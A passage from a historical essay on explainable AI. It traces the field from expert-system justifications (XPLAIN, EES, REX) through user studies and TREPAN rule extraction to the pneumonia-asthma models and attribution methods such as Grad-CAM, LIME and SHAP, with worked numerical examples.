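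In one of Swartout's examples, the finished program finds a calcium level of 13, above its threshold of 11, so it multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20.

If the doctor asks why the program needs the calcium level, the generator finds the current step in the tree and begins with the goal above it, which is to anticipate toxicity. It then fills in the blanks in the principle's pattern and puts it into words, explaining that raised calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. Finally, it states the method, which is to reduce the dose if calcium is high. If the doctor has just seen the same explanation for potassium, the generator shortens this one and points out the similarity.

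To exclude record-keeping from the answers, Swartout attached a label called a viewpoint to steps that would interest only programmers. The generator omits those steps from explanations for doctors and can include them for someone maintaining the program. He attributed the better explanations to the writer's record, since the routines that produced the English differed little from the old ones.

Unlike a textbook paragraph about calcium, XPLAIN's justifications were faithful, because they cited the facts that had led the writer to produce the instruction. But they explained only why the dose should be lowered, not why it should be multiplied by 0.8 instead of 0.7. They also left out the checks on combining reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two conditions have additive effects is a medical question.

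Writing down the principles exposed a mistake in the original program. The old Digitalis Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, as raised calcium does. Under XPLAIN's principle, myxedema failed the additivity check. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, but does not increase sensitivity to it. The program should have accounted for myxedema when calculating excretion. The old explanations had described the faulty step accurately, including the 0.67, but gave no one a reason to doubt it.

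This is good evidence that justifications help with debugging, but it is a single case, and the system's own designer found the error while building the system. Swartout did not report a trial in which doctors used XPLAIN's explanations to make decisions.

Swartout was also willing to give up some faithfulness for clarity. A later version of the Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose on a sliding scale as potassium fell, where the old one had used a single threshold. He suggested that a future system might first describe the adjustment as a single threshold, as a teacher's "white lie", and then correct it, though XPLAIN did not do this.

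### Explanations as conversations

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California, where he, Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore developed these ideas into the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework with DARPA funding. EES kept XPLAIN's separation of facts from methods, and its automatic writer recorded a "design history" much like the refinement structure. Its main addition was a record of the explanations themselves.

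In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris illustrates this with a system that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. The user asks for a program that is easier to maintain, and the system recommends replacing the command `setq` with `setf`, which also stores a value. When the user asks "Why?", the system replies that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain and that this replacement does so.

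The user asks "Why?" again. EES treats this as a question about its last statement, whereas MYCIN's WHY command would have moved up to the next goal and explained why the system was trying to improve maintainability, which the user had requested. EES answers that a replacement improves maintainability when the new command has a more general use than the old one, and that `setf` can store a value in any "generalized variable" while `setq` works only with simple ones. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?" The system responds with examples.

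The second answer came from the design history. While building the system, the writer had to apply changes that improve maintainability but found no method for doing so. It used a definition in the domain model to restate the goal as applying changes whose result is more general than the original. It recorded this restatement, which the explanation repeats.

*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that records what it was trying to achieve with each explanation in a conversation, how it went about it, and what it assumed about the user. When the user said "Huh?", this record showed that a definition had already failed, so the system tried examples.

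Paris concedes that some programmers will deny that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. She considers the explanation especially valuable to them because it shows the reasoning behind the recommendation. A programmer who thinks generality is a poor guide to maintainability can reject the advice for that reason, but could not have done so from a trace of the rule alone.

When the user first asks "Why?", the system's internal goal is to persuade the user to make the change. But Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first among their requirements and held that a system must generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. Under that rule, the system can choose which recorded differences between two commands to mention, but it cannot invent a better one. It can still leave out a difference that counts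 against its advice, so fidelity in this sense does not guarantee a balanced explanation.

### REX and reconstructed explanations

Michael Wick and William Thompson rejected the requirement that an explanation follow the program's reasoning. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992), they argued that existing explanations were little more than traces, and so suited the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. They had written earlier that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and bring in other knowledge to support the result (Wick and Thompson, 1989).

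People explaining how they solved a problem don't recount every step, and may add an argument they thought of only afterwards. Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX that treats explanation as a separate problem to be solved after the expert system has finished. According to Lacave and Díez, the expert system passes on a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which of them the explanation should cover. Another module then uses its own knowledge of the subject to build an argument that justifies the selected clues, and a translator puts the argument into English.

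This frees the explanation from the program's detours and the odd order of its rules, and also allows it to contain arguments the program never used. Suppose an expert system identifies the right organism through a faulty rule. A reconstructed explanation could support the same conclusion with sound medicine and leave the faulty rule out. For a doctor deciding how to treat this patient, that might be better than a trace, because the argument is good whether or not the program used it. But the doctor would be wrong to conclude that the program reasons soundly and will do as well on the next patient, and the explanation would not help an engineer find the fault.

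REX was an early example of what is now called a post hoc explainer. How much faithfulness it loses depends on how many clues pass the filter and how closely the new argument follows them. It fails Moore and Paris's standard because it draws on knowledge that the expert system did not use to solve the problem.

### Rationales after the fact, and the price of writing them

By 1993 Clancey doubted that even the best justification could be the real and final reason for a rule. He had once thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, an account of why people modelled something as they did. He wrote that people can come up with any number of rationalisations for or against a model as circumstances change. A useful rationale would describe what had gone wrong with the previous model in practice, so that people could build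 a better one.

Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have described the rules as the project's representations of what three particular doctors knew. He also regretted treating students as people who simply lacked the knowledge in the rules. If he could start again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

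XPLAIN partly escapes this criticism because its automatic program writer used the principles to produce the code, so the record of how they led to the code is not a rationalisation. But Swartout had worked out many of those principles by trying to reproduce what the old Digitalis Advisor did, and the domain model was still one group's account of the heart. Even a faithful record of how the program follows from these assumptions cannot show that they are right.

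People also had to write this knowledge by hand. To turn MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, researchers spent many hours with the doctors who had written them just working out what each condition was for. Clancey warned that his framework might turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". Greater detail could also make a program more fragile. A general instruction to ask broad questions first is easy to write, but a program that includes the reasons for it needs information on how common each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry.

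Swartout had planned to write XPLAIN's records by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He changed his mind when he saw that a good explanation and an automatic programmer need much the same knowledge, and he suspected there was no easier way to produce explanations based on a real understanding of the program. XPLAIN covered major portions of the Digitalis Advisor but not all of it. Moore and Paris report that developers used EES to diagnose faults in a space station and in computer networks, and to advise doctors in cardiac intensive care, and that much of the explanation machinery carried over from one subject to another. But Paris describes the systems her group built as demonstration-size, and calls capturing a system's complete design rationale "a daunting task".

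Lacave and Díez reviewed the field in 2004 and found that real applications seldom used any of these methods, and that most expert systems of the time gave poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

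## User experiments and the first explanations of learned models, 1990 to 2012

By 1990 the builders of expert systems had detailed ideas about what an explanation should contain, but hardly any evidence of how explanations affected readers. Teach and Shortliffe had surveyed doctors about programs that most had never used, and Swartout's trials of the Digitalis Advisor were informal. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers in information systems, a branch of business studies, ran experiments with working professionals. Meanwhile, more and more programs learned their models from data, and many of these models contained no rules that an explanation program could translate into English.

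### Experiments with auditors and insolvency specialists

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, along with trace, justification and strategy explanations. If such a system concluded that a company had set aside too little money for customers' unpaid bills, a trace would list the figures and rules behind that conclusion. A justification might add that customers who are already three months late often never pay, and a strategy explanation might describe the plan to check the largest debts first. Clancey had found that MYCIN provided traces but lacked justification and strategy explanations.

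The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This gave experimental support to Clancey and Swartout's work on justification, but for a narrower claim than theirs. Ye and Johnson measured how far the auditors' beliefs moved towards the system's advice, not how well the auditors could judge it, which was what Swartout had wanted for doctors.

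Twenty people is a small sample for comparing three types of explanation, but Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive explanation can do the most harm in those fields, because someone who accepts a wrong conclusion may never find out.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments of the period and used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain the appeal of justifications. In Toulmin's model, data support a claim, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. For MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the data are the child's age, the claim is that the doctor should not prescribe the drug, and the warrant is the rule itself. The backing, which the rule omits, is that the drug damages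 the teeth. Gregor and Benbasat predicted that explanations with adequate backing would be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and acceptance.

Their review also found that users looked for an explanation when something in the output seemed odd, when they wanted to learn, or when they needed a particular piece of knowledge to continue. They tended not to look for one if it took too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where they would not get in the way, or putting them behind a link, and making them specific to the user's case.

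Many early experiments used simulated systems that explained a recommendation only after giving it. In *Explanation provision and use in an intelligent decision aid*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2004) instead built explanations into a working system. In 2006 the same group reported an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior, used a fully functioning system for a complex judgement. The system could explain its recommendation and also, while the user was still entering information, how pieces of that information were related.

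The junior staff used the explanations available during data entry more, and they looked up more definitions. The partners and managers more often consulted explanations of the final recommendation, and were more interested in procedures. People were more likely to follow the recommendation when the system offered explanations. The more explanations of the recommendation the experts read, the more closely they followed it.

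That last finding is hard to interpret because the experts chose what to read. The explanations may have persuaded them, or experts who already found the recommendation sensible may have been more willing to read about it.

### Accepting good advice and bad advice

Both experiments showed that explanations move people towards a system's advice. Neither result shows whether the extra agreement went to good advice or bad.

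Suppose a system advises on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, users accept the advice in 60 cases, and it is right in 50 of them. They also reject 10 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 60 cases. Now suppose that explanations raise acceptance to 75 cases. If the advice is right in all 15 extra cases, users decide correctly in 75. If it is wrong in 10 of the 15, they decide correctly in only 55, fewer than without explanations. An experiment that measured only acceptance would show the same increase either way.

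Gregor and Benbasat concluded that well-designed explanations improved users' performance as well as their opinion of the system. But better average performance doesn't show that people have learned to tell good advice from bad. In the example, someone who accepted everything without reading it would get 80 cases right, more than either group. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often tends to improve their results. To measure appropriate reliance, experimenters have to record acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, as many experiments since 2018 have done.

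In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how well the person and the system perform together. They also wanted researchers to report participants, tasks, measures and control conditions much more fully, as in experimental psychology. They accepted persuasion as a goal of explanation only if it follows from understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

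### Growing a decision tree from a neural network

A neural network contains no rules that a WHY command could translate. In the 1990s, some researchers responded with rule extraction, which aims to produce a readable description of what a trained network does. Many of the early methods worked only on networks with a particular structure or training procedure. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) avoided this restriction with TREPAN, a program that does not examine the network's internals. It feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and fits a decision tree to them, which is a branching series of questions that ends in a classification.

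Suppose a lender has a network that approves or refuses loans. TREPAN first runs the lender's old records through the network and labels each one with the network's decision. Whether the applicant repaid does not matter at this stage, because the tree is meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

TREPAN then searches for the question that best separates approvals from refusals, such as whether the applicant has a long credit history. An ordinary tree-growing program soon runs short of data, because each question divides the remaining records into smaller groups. TREPAN can add to a small group, such as applicants with short histories, by generating artificial applicants. It draws their other input values from the range found in the training data and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 real or artificial cases to choose each question.

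The program decides where to extend the tree by calculating a priority for each unfinished branch:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that 40% of applicants reach, with 90% agreement, has a priority of 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% agreement, has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN works on it first.

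TREPAN's questions can also combine several conditions, such as whether an applicant meets at least two of the following three: a steady job, a long history and no recent missed payment. An ordinary tree would need several questions for this. TREPAN stops extending a branch when it is very likely that nearly all cases there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

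They tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch on genes), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data. All the figures below come from cases held back from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
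|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were also compact. For protein coding, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. But Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility, which they found hard to measure, and did not report giving the trees to readers. A question with several conditions is harder to follow than a simple one, and the protein-coding tree had 36 conditions in total.

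The last column of the table measures agreement on outputs, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. In the promoter task, the tree and the network gave different answers in about 14% of cases, so in those cases the tree explained a decision the network had not made. Even where the answers matched, the two could have reached them in different ways, which was Rudin's objection to surrogates. The invented cases are another weakness. TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, so it may query the network about a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the output for such a case is weak evidence of how the network classifies real applicants. LIME, a much better-known surrogate method from 2016, also queries a model with altered inputs, but to explain one output at a time.

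The accuracy figures suggest that a user could also discard the network and let the tree make the decisions, in which case it would no longer matter whether the tree described the network correctly. On all four tasks the TREPAN tree was more accurate than the C4.5 tree, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. It was between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the network. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* describes a TREPAN tree that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network it came from.

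### Asthma and the pneumonia models

Lipton's example of a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death comes from a mid-1990s project in Pittsburgh. Doctors and computer scientists there wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which is cheaper than hospital and usually more comfortable. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the rest. One was a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers. They warned that it was difficult to see what such a network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

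Another of the eight was a set of learned rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) includes a rule that predicts high risk if the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60. Bruce Buchanan had helped lead the MYCIN project, and the rules look much like MYCIN's, with a certainty factor attached to each. In MYCIN a specialist supplied these numbers, but here the program calculated them from the patient records.

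Caruana (2017), who had worked on the project's neural networks, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors told the team that this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma also tend to notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner.

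The pattern was dangerous because the Pittsburgh group wanted to decide who should get hospital care. It would have been harmless in a model for predicting deaths under existing care, and Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future treatment would want to include it.

More testing on the same data would not have revealed the danger. One version of the rule-based model classified 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and only 15 of them died, matching the 1% death rate the doctors had asked for. But every patient in the test had received hospital treatment, including those with asthma. Cooper and colleagues stated that their method assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not check this assumption with the database, and a trial that randomly sent sick people home would have been unethical.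 The asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

### Choosing the readable model

The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. It was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team preferred logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

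Caruana and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy using AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did badly than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On one pneumonia dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

The larger gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. It comes from a second database of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and the models predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as death. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, report that logistic regression scored 0.829 when they trained it on 800 patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. They suspected a problem in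 how it selected its 102 variables. The learned rules scored 0.851 on the same test, and the difference from the best network's 0.863 was not statistically significant, so a readable model could have come very close to the network. Still, they argued that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease as common as pneumonia, and that researchers should seek the most accurate models possible.

Each rule was readable on its own, but the rule-based models in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each, so few people could have worked out what a whole model would do. Also, people can only find a pattern by reading a model if the model has learned it. The rule learner did not produce rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not notice until much later that the data contained similar patterns for those conditions.

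They came to light when Caruana and colleagues returned to the hospital data with a newer kind of interpretable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It calculates a risk score in this form:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. Each g covers two inputs together and appears as a heat map. The model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pairs. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^−score), so a score of about −2.2 means a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35 to the score, which raises that risk to about 14% if everything else is average.

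This model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and was the most accurate of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared on these data. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could delete a suspect term or redraw its graph without retraining the model. Caruana advised against removing asthma from the data beforehand, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing could then carry part of the same pattern without anyone noticing.

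The graphs also exposed oddities in the records. The heart rate graph had a strange shape because the database contained no values between 40 and 120. It used zero for both normal and missing measurements, a convention that Cooper and colleagues had noted in 1997. Other features were harder to interpret. Risk jumped at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues warned against reading the graphs as showing causes, since the model had learned only correlations.

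The pneumonia case is good evidence that readable models help people find faults. Its faults were real, whereas Davis created the one in his TEIRESIAS demonstration by deleting a rule. But the account was given from memory about twenty years later, and the project's papers of 1995 and 1997 do not mention the asthma rule. The 2015 model confirms that the pattern was in the data. It is reasonable to infer that the neural network had learned it too, but nobody could inspect the network to check. A TREPAN tree of 15 questions might not have settled the matter, since it could have matched the network on most patients without including a question about asthma.

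### Film recommendations and simulated soldiers

By 2000 many people were seeing learned predictions on shopping and entertainment websites. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl studied explanations for collaborative filtering, which predicts how much someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Such a system contains no theory of why people like films, so it cannot justify a recommendation as XPLAIN justified a dose, but it can show the ratings behind the prediction. The most compelling explanation for users was a bar chart that grouped the ratings from people with similar tastes. Herlocker and colleagues found that explanations could make people more willing to accept the system, but they had only begun to explore whether explanations helped anyone choose better films.

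Schwalbe and Finzel trace the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, which described Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the US Army used to train infantry commanders. After a mission, players could ask the simulated soldiers what they had done and why. Van Lent and colleagues took the idea from the explanation facilities of medical expert systems, and the soldiers' behaviour was programmed rather than learned. Thirteen years later, DARPA used the same name for a research programme that mainly studied deep neural networks and other models learned from data.

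## Attribution methods for opaque models, 2013 to 2018

In 2012 a deep neural network won by a wide margin in the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It was a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote of such networks that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well". They made pictures of the patterns that each layer responded to, and used them to design a network that beat the 2012 winner. Like MYCIN's RULE command, these pictures were first a debugging tool for the system's builders.

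Rule extraction was a poor fit for such networks. TREPAN's trees were readable because each question was about something meaningful, such as the length of a credit history. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers, and a question about any one of them would mean nothing to a reader. Most well-known methods from these years instead leave the network unchanged and produce a feature attribution, with one number for each input. For images, people usually draw these numbers as a heat map, called a saliency map.

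### Gradient saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for images very close to a given image I₀, a linear function approximates it:

score(I) ≈ w · I + b

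Here w is the gradient of the score at I₀. It lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a category, such as "dog".
2. Calculate the gradient of that category's score with respect to every pixel. This uses backpropagation, the same procedure that adjusts a network during training, but leaves the network unchanged.
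3. Ignore the signs, and for each pixel keep the largest of its three colour values.
4. Draw the results as a heat map.

The method is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network. The network had learned from 1.2 million photographs labelled by category, with no information on where the objects were, but the bright pixels in the maps still tended to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. This shows that the maps can find objects, but it is weaker evidence that they show what the network relied on, which may not be the object.

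The toy credit score, 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, shows what a gradient measures. The approved applicant has a steady job and a long credit history, so a = b = 1. The score changes with a at a rate of 4 + 6b = 10, and with b at a rate of 2 + 6a = 8. In this formula, those are also the points the applicant would lose by losing only the job or only the history. But they add up to 18, while the applicant scored only 12 points more than someone with neither. Adding the two rates counts the 6-point bonus twice, because losing either the job or the history would forfeit it.

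### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps show fine detail, but for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" can look almost the same. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by using the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer contains many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks the paper describes, that shows where one learned pattern appears in the image.

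Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the category's score over the map's cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the chosen category, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

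Suppose the category is "tiger cat". One feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with 4 for stripes and 0 for ears gets a heat of 2. A cell with 1 for stripes and 5 for ears totals −1, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid over the photograph.

The result shows roughly where the cat is but not which details matter, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by a fine-grained gradient map. They showed crowd workers maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with the fine-grained map alone.

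Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find gender bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training set had 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82% on a separate test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair, but they did not show that gender was the cue. The researchers inferred that themselves, then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the network, which then scored 90%.

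Another of their tests shows a limit of the method, although they presented it as a strength. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for people to notice, but the network was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" (the breed of dog) and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. The method can therefore produce a sensible heat map for a category that the network has almost completely ruled out.

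### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any kind of model because it only needs to run the model on new inputs, whereas gradient methods need access to the inside of a network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain one prediction at a time, so its surrogate, unlike a TREPAN tree, only has to match the model near one case.

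LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for photographs they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It can switch each part off by deleting the word or turning the patch grey. It then works as follows:

1. Create thousands of variants of the input by switching off random parts.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
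4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the parts that are switched on, using no more than K parts.

The weights in this linear model are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

L measures how badly g imitates the opaque model f. For each variant z, it squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies the result by the nearness weight π(z). The list z′ records which parts are on, D is the distance from the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than K parts, so g can use at most K. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most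 weights to zero, and then fits the final weights.

Suppose LIME uses each of the toy score's four possible cases once, and σ is set so that the weight halves with every input that changes. The approved applicant's case has a weight of 1, the two cases with one change have ½ each, and the case with neither a job nor a history has ¼. The best linear fit gives 8 points to the job and 6 to the history. A smaller σ moves these figures towards 10 and 8, the same as the gradient, and a larger one moves them towards 7 and 5. The surrogate predicts a score of about 21.3 for the applicant instead of 22, because LIME does not require an exact match even for the case it is explaining. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, advises users to check how closely the surrogate follows the model around that case.

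Some behaviour cannot be explained in terms of the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch can account for the label, since every patch is sepia. Explanations could also be slow to compute. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

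Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. Crowd workers then looked at LIME's explanations and marked words they thought the model should not use. When the researchers retrained the model without those words, its accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had no expertise in machine learning and had never seen those pages. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of people's time.

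### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

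The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, two of which were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which picked out the snow, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

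| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiments with auditors and insolvency specialists had measured whether explanations made people accept advice. Here the students were right to lose trust, and most of them could now say what was wrong. However, no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it couldn't show whether LIME's explanations would have made people suspicious of any model, good or bad. Reliance on snow is also easy to see in a heat map, because the snow is separate from the animal. If a classifier relied on the colour of the animal's fur, the heat map would highlight the animal, as it would for a good classifier.

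### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights and penalty were rules of thumb. They wanted a method based on stated principles and found it in game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members in 1953. Other researchers had already applied Shapley's method to models by treating the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings.

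To calculate Shapley values, start from a baseline and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Then average each input's change over every possible order. For the approved applicant and a baseline of (0, 0), someone with neither a job nor a long history, there are two orders:

- Job first: the job adds 4 points, then the history adds 8.
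- History first: the history adds 2 points, then the job adds 10.

The job's average is 7 and the history's is 5. Together they make up the whole rise of 12, from 10 to 22, and each input gets half of the 6-point bonus. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that does not include i. v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have been switched, so the last bracket is the change from adding i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½.

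Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up. They showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, plus the baseline score, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's number does not fall.

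This result is strong, but it applies only once someone has defined v(S), because most models cannot run with some inputs left blank. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), defines v(S) as the model's average output across cases that share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The starting point is then the average score instead of the score of an applicant with neither the job nor the history. If all four types of applicant are equally common, the average score is 14.5. The approved applicant scores 7.5 points above it, and SHAP attributes 4.25 of those points to the job and 3.25 to the history.

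In practice, software has to approximate these values because the number of sets S doubles with every extra input, and each set needs its own average. Programs usually test only a sample of the sets, and fill in the missing inputs with values from other cases in the data. Filling them in this way treats the inputs as independent, so it can produce unrealistic cases, as TREPAN can.

One of the approximations, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. It runs the same kind of regression without a complexity penalty, and gives each variant the weight

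(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of inputs switched on, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With four inputs, a variant with one or three on has a weight of 0.25, and a variant with two on has a weight of 0.125. When all or none are on, the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in both cases. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression produces Shapley values.

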